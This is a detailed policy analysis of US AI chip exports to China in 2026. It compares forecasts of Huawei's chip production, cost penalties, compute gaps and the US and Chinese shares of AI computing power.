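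Just after Trump's decision, McGuire argued that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. His own assumptions support this. In his high case, Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, half of them Ascend 910Cs and half the newer Ascend 950s, and four million 950s in 2027. A 910C has about 80% of the H200's processing power and a 950 about half, so Huawei's output would equal roughly 1.3 million H200s in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. With the imports, China would gain the equivalent of 4.3 million H200s in 2026. Huawei could match that in 2028 only by more than doubling its 2027 output of computing power.

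The three million was hypothetical, however, and the January 2026 rule, which caps exports at half the American volume, wouldn't have allowed it. IFP's two studies imply that Nvidia made about 3.2 million H100s and H200s in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s sold to American customers, the cap would have been 1.6 million.

### Why a sale moves the two measures by different amounts

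Suppose the US government lets one Chinese developer buy 10,000 H200s at Nvidia's normal price. The developer's cost penalty for work done on those chips immediately falls from about 3, a reasonable figure for 8-bit training on Huawei's newest chips, to between 1.5 and 1.9. The compute gap hardly changes, because 10,000 H200s only match the 8-bit speed of 4,000 B300s.

If Washington licenses more chips at the same price, more developers get the lower penalty, but the penalty doesn't fall further for developers who already have it. The compute gap, however, shrinks with every shipment. The next table applies IFP's formula in 8-bit arithmetic, assuming that smuggling continues and supply can expand. For a developer buying at Nvidia's price, the penalty is the same in every row after the first.

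| H200s reaching China in 2026 | What the number represents | Compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ban with smuggling | 9.8 |
| 50,000 | Roughly Nvidia's reported licensed sales | 9.5 |
| 200,000 | Reported ceiling on Beijing's approvals | 8.5 |
| 600,000 | Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 6.8 |
| 1.6 million | Most that the January rule could have allowed | 4.5 |
| 3 million | McGuire's scenario | 3.0 |

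The two measures are still connected through the resale price. When only a few H200s get through, companies without an allocation bid up the resale price until an H200 is no better value than the alternatives. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. At October's mainland asking price of about $850,000 per server, IFP's method gives a penalty of 3.1, about the same as for Huawei's chips. Blackwell servers cost even more, at over 20 million yuan each, according to the November report in AsiaOne. A small licensed volume therefore helps the companies that receive it but does little to lower the price for others.

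A chip sale can also narrow the compute gap without making training cheaper. At the prices IFP gives, 8-bit computation costs about 3.7 times as much on an H20 as on a B300. A developer with access to Huawei's chips would not lower its training costs by switching to H20s. But a million H20s, about as many as Nvidia made in 2024, would add as much 8-bit computing power to China's total as 150,000 H200s.

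Number formats also affect the two measures unequally. If American developers learned to train in 4-bit, the penalty for an H200 buyer would triple to 4.4. With three million H200s in China, the compute gap would rise only from 3.0 to 5.5, because many American chips can't use the format, while China's smuggled Blackwells can.

### How 2026 compared with the forecasts

Actual sales were far from any of these scenarios. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). At the end of that month, Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

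AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October. At the $40,000 to $55,000 per H200 that IFP cites, that would be 44,000 to 60,000 chips. The sales were 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. In IFP's conservative B30A scenario, China's share of Nvidia's revenue was 22%.

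The forecasters mainly misjudged the Chinese government. IFP expected Chinese limits on Nvidia imports to be short-lived or to shrink, and McGuire called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". But China still held back most of the imports after the US offered a much better chip. Forecasts that derive sales volume from American rules alone leave out Chinese policy, which turned out to matter more.

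The Substrate, an online publication, made a more cautious forecast before the summer. It expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000.

| Source of China's 2026 computing power | Share | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | About 60% | 192,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | About 25% | 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | About 15% | 48,000 |

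The first row corresponds to between 490,000 and 730,000 H200s, depending on whether one compares chips by 8-bit speed or by TPP. That range includes the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong, so the forecast was about right if those count as acquired. If only the roughly 50,000 in Nvidia's accounts count and the other rows hold, China's total is about 145,000 B300-equivalents, just below the bottom of the interval. The Substrate also forecasts only about half as much domestic production as IFP does. Replacing 167,000 with 80,000 in IFP's formula would raise the gap under a perfect ban from 31 to about 65.

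None of these totals include rented chips. The Substrate notes that the largest cluster ByteDance leases from Oracle, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer, almost as many as The Substrate expected China to acquire in total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI computing power by more than 60%. The November 2026 rule on remote access may therefore affect China's supply more than the end of H200 sales. Those sales added less than 2% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China has.

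### Do exports add to China's supply or replace domestic chips?

Every compute gap above rests on the assumption that an imported chip adds to China's total and leaves domestic production unchanged. IFP gives two reasons for this assumption. Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand, so Huawei will sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Beijing can also guarantee customers for Huawei by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure and steering public purchases.

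The figures for memory support the first reason, at least for 2026. IFP cites a projection that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will produce 2.2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory that year, enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. Each H200 comes with six stacks, so three million H200s would bring in 18 million, about eight times CXMT's projected output. China can't legally buy these stacks separately.

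Large sales would increase China's total computing power in the short run even if the premise were completely wrong. McGuire's middle estimate of Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to about 650,000 H200s. If importing three million H200s drove Huawei out of the market, China would still end the year with more than four times as much new computing power as it would have had without the imports.

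The better argument for sales is that a ban would strengthen Huawei in later years. Huawei needs customers to pay for its next chips and engineers to improve its software, and a ban gives it both. Chinese developers have little reason to put up with Huawei's less reliable software if they can get Nvidia chips, but if they can't, they must help to fix it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reports. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, reports that the rollout of Chinese chips seems to have accelerated as controls tightened. Developers have begun to optimise models for these chips and to use them for some training runs. On this view, selling H200s now reduces the US lead for a year or two but slows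 a rival's growth for much longer.

In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes the equivalent of 2 million H200s in 2027. If it doubled that in 2028, selling China 3 million H200s would lower China's total only if the sales eliminated more than half of Huawei's production over the two years. In his middle case, where Huawei makes half as much, the sales would have to eliminate all of its production just to leave China's total unchanged. The argument for sales is therefore strongest if Huawei can produce on a huge scale.

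SMIC may have enough capacity to make millions of Ascend processor dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough, and conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But the dies also need memory to become working AI chips, so these figures don't contradict IFP's forecast of a shortage in 2026.

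IFP also doubts that sales would slow the development of Huawei's software. Beijing had already made DeepSeek use Huawei's chips even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia hardware, and a training run failed as a result. IFP takes this as a sign that Chinese developers will help Huawei whether or not the sales happen, by choice or under pressure. That seems right for companies that Beijing can direct so closely, but it is less convincing for the many smaller ones, which would probably choose whichever chip is easiest to use.

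Beijing's conduct in 2026 gives each side some support. The government steers finished models towards running on Chinese processors, presumably because it believes that imports would take some of its chipmakers' customers, as supporters of sales have argued. But the same protection stops American sales from doing much damage to Huawei, however many chips Washington approves.

The tripled price of H200 servers is good evidence that domestic chips weren't meeting demand for training, so the few H200s that arrived almost certainly added to China's supply. The orders for three million graphics cards suggest that demand for running models also exceeded what Huawei could deliver. Both reflect the shortages of 2026. If Chinese memory production catches up, Huawei could finish far more of the chips it has dies for, and imports would then be more likely to replace Huawei's chips.

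## Forecasts of how many AI chips China can make and buy

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, that share would still be around 1% in 2028. The supply of chips determines whether a Chinese developer can buy computing power at all, while a cost penalty reflects only its price.

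### When chips are rationed

A cost penalty is only meaningful if the restricted developer can buy enough chips. If only 99,999 chips are for sale, a developer that needs 100,000 can't buy the last one at any price. A penalty based only on chips that were sold doesn't account for this shortage.

Scharre's projected frontier run for 2027 would hit this limit. It needs 8.0 × 10^27 operations, which would occupy about 1.2 million H100s for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. That is roughly the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, judging by Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which puts Huawei's Horinger site at 7% of its size. At a penalty of 3, the run would cost about $11 billion. Chinese companies could raise that much, but Huawei couldn't supply enough chips, because the run would need a third more computing power than its entire output in 2026, or about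 5% of Nvidia's.

The limit is less strict for a single company, which can outbid other Chinese buyers or train for longer on fewer chips. With 100,000 H100s, the same run would take more than three years. Outbidding only moves chips between Chinese companies and doesn't raise the national total.

American developers face shortages too. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast they can build data centres, because new chip factories take years to build. American developers can't buy unlimited chips at Nvidia's list price either, but they are competing for a far larger supply than Chinese developers are.

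### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip production from how much memory the company can get. The table's last column treats each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as 0.76 of one. The column adds up to about 870,000 H100 equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
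| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the total computing power of Huawei's chips reaches 6% of Nvidia's.

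Half of Huawei's chips, the 950PRs, are also of limited use for training. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a finished model reads a prompt, which needs relatively little memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis considers this kind of slower memory unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Without the 950PR, Huawei's output is just under 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of Nvidia's.

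Two thirds of the chips that have HBM depend on foreign supplies. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 restriction took effect. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. Those 7 million stacks were enough for nearly 900,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025.

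### From memory wafers to finished chips

For 2027 and 2028, when the foreign stockpile should be gone, Epoch AI's main forecast includes only HBM made in China. Its model amounts to this:

Huawei's output = memory wafers × Huawei's share × usable memory per wafer × computing power per gigabyte of memory

Most of the wafers come from CXMT, which made almost no HBM before 2026. Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A smaller Chinese company, XMC, would add a tenth as much. Huawei would get all of XMC's output but only part of CXMT's (75% in 2026 and 65% in 2028), because other Chinese chip designers are competing for it.

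Epoch AI says that its timing assumptions cut its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four. It assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, so the chips Huawei finishes in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT expanded HBM production steadily, it started about 100,000 HBM wafers in that period. Multiplying the year-end rate of 30,000 a month by twelve would give 360,000.

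With XMC's contribution, Huawei gets about 85,000 of these wafers and makes 240,000 Ascend chips from them, just under three per wafer. Together, these chips have 0.5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. By 2028, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows about eightfold, to just under a million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's output reaches nearly 100 million.

Counting only Chinese HBM, Huawei's share roughly doubles between 2026 and 2028. The headline share falls from 4% to 1% because only the 2026 figure includes foreign and slower memory.

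Smuggling could raise the 2028 figure, but Huawei would probably still produce far less than Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese makers, it would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory alone would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers this much smuggling implausible. Estimates of how much Huawei smuggles now are largely guesswork. Epoch AI infers the amount from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. SemiAnalysis believed by September 2025 that public exposure had stopped that trade, though other routes might exist.

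Comparing only Huawei and Nvidia also leaves out other companies on both sides. If the rest of China's HBM goes into chips about as good as Huawei's, Chinese output in 2028 would be nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million. On the American side, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

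### Memory supply and performance per chip

Epoch AI splits the production gap into two ratios: the companies' usable HBM and the computing power they get per gigabyte of it. Multiplying the two gives the total gap. For Huawei, the table counts only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia relative to Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 | about 100 |
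| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

In 2026 memory accounts for most of the gap. By 2028 the two factors contribute almost equally, and Huawei would produce only a ninth of Nvidia's computing power even if it had as much HBM as Nvidia.

The factor of nine depends partly on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes, although early reports gave it 1,000. With 1,000 gigabytes per chip, the same memory supply would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips. If Nvidia made nothing else that year, the total gap would fall from about 100 to roughly 25.

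Huawei could also use less memory per chip. Epoch AI's smuggling scenario implies about 270 gigabytes of memory for each H100-equivalent that Huawei makes, while an H100 has 80. At the H100's ratio, the same total memory would support more than three times as much computing power. Such chips would be worse at running large models, and supplying that much computing power would take more than three times as many logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. In a memory shortage, Huawei's output would then depend on how many of these dies SMIC could make.

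### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20% denser, so better manufacturing will contribute little to this. The rest of the fourfold gain, a factor of about 3.3, must come mainly from putting more silicon in each chip. The 950 has two dies of around 400 mm², so the 970 might need about 2,700 mm² in total. Each 970 would then use more than three times as much of SMIC's output as a 950.

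Both Epoch AI and McGuire expect Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's during 2027, compared with five to seven times before. Part of this increase comes from the timing of chip releases. Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 is the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin divided by that of Huawei's Ascend 950. The ratio falls to about nine when the Ascend 960 arrives at the end of 2027, and Nvidia's Rubin Ultra could then raise it to as much as 18.

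Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies on top of each other. It has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and doesn't plan to use the technique in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Epoch AI illustrates why large dies are harder to stack. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. Both dies in a two-layer stack must work, so about half of the phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from the large dies.

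These percentages assume that Huawei stacks dies without testing them first. Huawei could avoid much of the loss by testing them, and US rules don't restrict the machines that bond individually tested dies. Heat and power supply would still be harder to manage in a large AI chip. Nvidia may also start stacking dies before Huawei does, since its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on a much denser process.

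### Where the forecasts disagree

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how many Ascend chips could be made with SMIC's logic dies in 2027. The table compares its range with the other forecasts. The forecasts differ mostly because they assume different components are scarce.

| Forecast | What limits production | Ascends in 2026 | Ascends in 2027 |
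|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | Assumed from public estimates | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | Twice the middle case | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | Memory from all sources | 1.5 million | – |
| Epoch AI | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis | Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis | Logic dies | over 5 million | – |
| Goujon and colleagues | Logic dies | – | 1.2 million to over 6 million |

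SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for wafer figures. SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026. It expected Huawei to use up its foreign memory by the end of 2025 and gave little weight to chips with slower memory. Chips with foreign memory and chips with slower memory account for nearly 1.2 million of Epoch AI's 1.5 million.

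The estimate of more than 5 million assumes that memory doesn't limit Huawei's production. A rough calculation gives a similar number. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for Ascends, got 80 910C dies from each wafer and half of them worked, that would be enough for 4.8 million two-die chips a year. The result depends heavily on the yield. Goujon and colleagues' high case also assumes that half of the dies work, and it gives Ascends half of China's 7 nm capacity. Their low case halves that share but produces only a fifth as many chips, which implies a yield of about 20%.

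SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, capacity that SMIC adds after April produces no finished Ascends that year.

McGuire is more sceptical about SMIC than SemiAnalysis is. He notes that the 950 has less processing power than the 910C it follows, and suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the earlier Ascend dies. But if Huawei ships 750,000 950PRs in 2026, it will need 1.5 million working dies, most likely from SMIC. That would support SemiAnalysis's view that logic is no longer the main constraint.

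McGuire assumes that Huawei makes two million Ascend 950s in 2027, instead of deriving production from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That is more than twice as many as Chinese HBM would support if yields stayed at the 2026 level implied by Epoch AI's figures. To reach two million, Huawei would need better yields, smuggled HBM or to fit a large share of the chips with slower memory.

Even so, McGuire expects Huawei's middle-case output to fall to 1% of Nvidia's in 2027, because he is also more optimistic about Nvidia. The two million chips he expects Huawei to make equal about a million H100s, so a 1% share implies that Nvidia will make around 100 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI doesn't expect that many until 2028. Part of the difference arises because McGuire's measure includes Nvidia's fast 4-bit arithmetic. In his high case, Huawei's share falls from 5% in 2025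 to 2% in 2027.

Official estimates have been no more accurate. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. The department may not have counted chips made from TSMC dies. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies.

### Forecasts beyond 2028

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories start processing 2 million wafers a month of DRAM, the ordinary memory used to build HBM, and use 30% of them for HBM. That is eighteen times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028. If Nvidia's output doubled in both 2029 and 2030, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 3% to 4.5% of Nvidia's.

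The 2 million wafers are well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, but forecasts of Chinese memory have been rising fast. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* cites a Citrini Research model in which CXMT reaches 350,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI reports that analysts now expect CXMT to triple its capacity by 2030, which would bring it to about a million. China would also need to turn this capacity into HBM, and its HBM is still two generations behind the best.

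New controls could also slow the expansion. Goujon and colleagues find that foreign companies still have about three quarters of China's market for chip-making equipment. The MATCH Act, which Congress was considering for the defence bill, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop maintaining restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Without spare parts and servicing, these machines would gradually fail. Epoch AI's forecasts assume rising output, so even its 1% figure could be too high if such a law passed.

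Electricity is unlikely to limit how many AI chips China can use. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China could power the equivalent of 110 gigawatts of data centres running Nvidia's Blackwell chips, after allowing for China's less efficient hardware. If each H100-equivalent used as much power as at Meta's Aiken site, that would be enough for about 125 million of them, several times Huawei's output in the optimistic 2030 case.

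Goujon and colleagues also look ahead to 2035, with two scenarios that they say are not predictions. In the one that favours China, its share of the world's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below rises from 7% to 25%, and it makes half of the world's memory. Their account of this scenario is inconsistent about whether China has its own EUV machines by then. They describe a breakthrough to EUV-class capability in the main text, but say in the appendix that a lack of EUV still holds China back.

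The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of the export controls stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if Washington enforces them strictly and extends them to key equipment and components. It gives no production figures, so these dates cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's forecasts.

### National shares of computing power

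The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. It expected both shares to stay about the same through 2027. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). It based this estimate on customs records and data on Chinese production.

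The American share is close to the forecast, while China's appears to have fallen by a third. But the AI Futures Project estimated the stock of chips at one date, whereas Epoch AI added up deliveries over nearly five years. Recent deliveries make up most of that total. If quarterly sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2024, about 60% of all computing power ever sold was sold in the past twelve months.

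Data on China are also incomplete. The AI Futures Project says a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers supports its shares. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters cover only verified systems and should be treated as lower bounds.

The result also depends on whether one counts chips by where they are or by who uses them. ChinaTalk breaks down the 2.8 million H100-equivalents it estimates China has:

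| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. The 1.8 million inside China are 9% of that total, close to Epoch AI's 10%. Including rented chips raises the share to 14%, close to the AI Futures Project's 15%. China's share may therefore have changed much less than the two headline figures suggest.

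According to a Chinese government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power (1.59 × 10^21 operations per second) at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which fits the estimate for chips inside China. It equals only half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

Counting by owner gives different shares. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance rents from Oracle counts as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of China's total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about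 a third of the country's computing power.

### Capital spending

American companies also spend far more than Chinese companies on data centres. Goujon and colleagues find that they spent five times as much in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. McGuire's ratio of seven is for cloud companies in late 2025, and he cites a Goldman Sachs projection that it will reach nine by 2027. The AI Futures Project's ratio of about four covers only AI chips.

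The figures for 2022 and 2023 suggest that a lack of chips to buy only partly explains low Chinese spending, though McGuire treats it as the main explanation. Chinese companies were already spending only a fifth as much as US companies in those years, even though they could legally buy A100s, A800s or H800s for nearly all of that period. The ratio of US to Chinese spending has since doubled. Tighter controls may have contributed, but so did a US investment boom that Chinese companies might not have matched even without them.

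These ratios are hard to reconcile with estimates of computing power. Epoch AI's national shares imply that the United States acquired about seven times as much computing power as China. If it also spent ten times as much, Chinese buyers would have paid less per unit than American ones, which contradicts every estimate of the cost penalty. Company accounts probably miss some Chinese purchases, such as those by smugglers and local governments, and American spending includes much besides AI chips. The AI Futures Project's ratio of four gives a more plausible penalty of 1.8, which suggests that chip spending is the better figure to use.

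## How the forecasts change with compute growth and hardware doubling times

The growth rate of training compute affects the dollar gap in Scharre's forecast but not the tenfold cost penalty. Growth rates within his uncertainty range put the 2027 gap anywhere from $11 billion to $129 billion. The rate of hardware improvement determines the penalty and affects the dollar gap much less than compute growth does. Newer data change both rates. For forecasts beyond 2027, the penalty depends most on how fast Chinese chips improve, and Scharre assumed they wouldn't improve.

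### Changing one input at a time

If a training run needs C operations, each developer pays C divided by the price-performance of its own chips:

penalty = (C ÷ price-performance of 2020 chips) ÷ (C ÷ price-performance of current chips)

C cancels out, leaving the price-performance of current chips divided by that of 2020 chips. The table shows the result for 2027 after changing one of Scharre's inputs at a time, mostly to the ends of his uncertainty ranges.

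| Input changed | New value | Frontier run, unrestricted | Cost penalty | Dollar gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $3.6 billion | 10 | $33 billion |
| Compute doubling time (7.0 months) | 5.7 months | $14 billion | 10 | $129 billion |
| | 8.6 months | $1.2 billion | 10 | $11 billion |
| Hardware doubling time (2.1 years) | 1.6 years | $2.2 billion | 21 | $43 billion |
| | 2.91 years | $5.8 billion | 5 | $25 billion |
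| Cut-off year (2020) | 2022 | $3.6 billion | 5 | $15 billion |
| Cost of GPT-4 ($50 million) | $30 million | $2.2 billion | 10 | $20 billion |
| | $90 million | $6.6 billion | 10 | $60 billion |

From the slowest hardware trend to the fastest, the penalty quadruples but the dollar gap less than doubles. Much of the rise in the penalty comes from the fall in the unrestricted developer's cost, from $5.8 billion to $2.2 billion. The restricted developer's cost, which largely determines the dollar gap, rises by only about half, from $31 billion to $45 billion.

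This assumes that developers choose the size of a training run and then pay what it costs. If they instead set a budget and buy as much computation as it allows, the unrestricted run costs $3.6 billion however fast hardware improves, and the same range of hardware trends gives a dollar gap of $16 billion to $72 billion.

The penalty stops growing if hardware stops improving. Scharre models a physical limit in which price-performance slows from 2027 and stops improving by 2035, as transistors approach the size of a silicon atom. Chips end up about as good as if progress had stopped abruptly in 2031. He doesn't apply this limit to restricted developers, but his formula would give them a penalty that levels off at a factor of about 38, or 2^(11/2.1), for 11 years of progress and a doubling time of 2.1 years. Across his range of hardware doubling times, the penalty would level off between 14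 and 117.

The dollar gap would keep growing because training runs would keep getting more expensive. With both the hardware limit and slower cost growth, Scharre projects that a frontier run would cost $30 billion in 2036. A restricted developer facing a 38-fold cost penalty would pay $1.1 trillion for the same run. He also cites an estimate, based on energy efficiency, that chips won't reach a fundamental limit until the mid-2040s, so the levelling-off could come much later.

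### Growth in training compute and chip supply

Scharre assumed that training compute would grow 3.3-fold a year, a rate based on a dataset of large models of all kinds since 2015. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings. Growth was already about that fast in 2024, when Epoch AI found rates of four- to fivefold a year under four different definitions of the leading models.

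At fivefold compute growth, Scharre's frontier training run for 2027 would cost the US $30 billion instead of $3.6 billion. China would still pay ten times as much as the US, but the gap would grow to about $270 billion.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The two estimates are consistent because the longer period includes a sixfold surge in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in its sales by July 2026.

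The compute gap depends on how fast chip supply grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei to make just under 1 million with Chinese memory in 2028. If Nvidia's output grew 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 250 times Huawei's in 2028. At 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 145 times Huawei's. Epoch AI's own forecast for Nvidia implies growth of 2.1-fold a year, which would make it about 100 times.

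The growth rate also depends on what is measured. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, but capacity for running AI agents, which also takes account of memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

Training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Training compute has been able to grow faster than chip supply so far because the leading developers use only part of the world's computing power and have been increasing their share. Epoch AI thinks they may capture a much larger share within a few years, in which case their growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

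Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027. If fivefold annual growth lost a third of its doublings, it would fall to about 2.9-fold. That is slightly below Scharre's rate, so his 7.0-month doubling time may fit the late 2020s better than the fivefold trend that has replaced it.

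### How the price-performance trend is measured

Epoch AI's newer trend shows hardware improving by 49% a year since 2023, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Using that rate in Scharre's formula would raise the 2027 cost penalty from 10 times to 17 times. The 90% interval for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, gives a penalty between 8 and 32 times.

But the new trend starts in 2023 and doesn't fit earlier years. If price-performance had doubled every 1.7 years since 2020, chips bought in early 2023 would have offered 3.4 times as much performance per dollar as an A100. On average, they offered only about 1.5 times as much. Applying the new rate to recent chips is therefore safer than extending it back to 2020.

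For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the computing power of all the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

TPP, the measure used in the export rules, is a chip's speed multiplied by bit width. Performance per dollar is averaged over purchases, so it can rise without a new chip if buyers switch to a better existing one. Most of the rise came after mid-2024, as spending shifted to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI gets annual growth of 49% by fitting a steady trend to all twelve quarters. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, or a doubling every 2.1 years, the same as Scharre's figure.

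Number formats account for part of the increase. TPP counts the B300's very fast 4-bit arithmetic in full. In 8-bit, however, the B300 is no faster than the B200 in Epoch AI's sales data, and it costs $43,000 instead of $37,000. Rating the B300 by its 8-bit speed lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 by almost a fifth. This lengthens the doubling time between the first and last quarters from 2.1 to 2.6 years. The longer time is more relevant for a developer who trains in 8-bit.

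Measuring every chip in the same number format would avoid this problem. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does this with 32-bit arithmetic, as did the study behind Scharre's figure of 2.1 years. This makes old and new chips comparable, but it leaves out the faster formats that developers now train in.

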